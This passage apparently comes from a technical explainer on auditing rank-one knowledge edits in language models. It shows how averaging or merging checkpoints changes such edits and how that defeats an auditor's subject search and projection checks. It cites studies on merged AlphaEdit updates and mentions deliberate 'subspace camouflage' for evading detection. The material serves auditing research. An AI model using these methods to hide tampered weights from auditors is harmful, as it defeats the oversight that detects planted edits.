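People often combine models that share a base by averaging their weights. If a publisher averages the edited checkpoint equally with the base, the difference from the base becomes half of ΔW. It is still rank one and its rows point in the same direction, so the subject search gives the same result, but the edited behaviour may disappear. In the small vocabulary example, the base output was (−1, 2) and the residual was (3, −1). Adding only half the residual gives (0.5, 1.5), which scores Rome at 0.5 and Paris at 1.5, so the model would answer "Paris" again.

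Averaging with a different fine-tuned model also adds half of that model's changes, so the auditor faces the same problem as after full fine-tuning. Some merging methods first delete the smallest entries of each difference, and that step alone can leave a rank-one difference no longer exactly rank one.

The measured effect of merging on edits varies between studies. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that merging reduced editing accuracy by about 5%, but it tested edits made by fine-tuning, which change the weights in a less concentrated way than ROME. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) studied organisations that make AlphaEdit edits separately and combine them in one model. Simple merging lowered edit success by 17.4 percentage points and put up to 14% of the merged update outside the directions that AlphaEdit's projection is meant to allow. An auditor who projected every candidate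 key with a single matrix P would miss that part of the update.

An editor can also weaken the subject match deliberately, as with subspace camouflage, at some cost to the model's accuracy on other facts.
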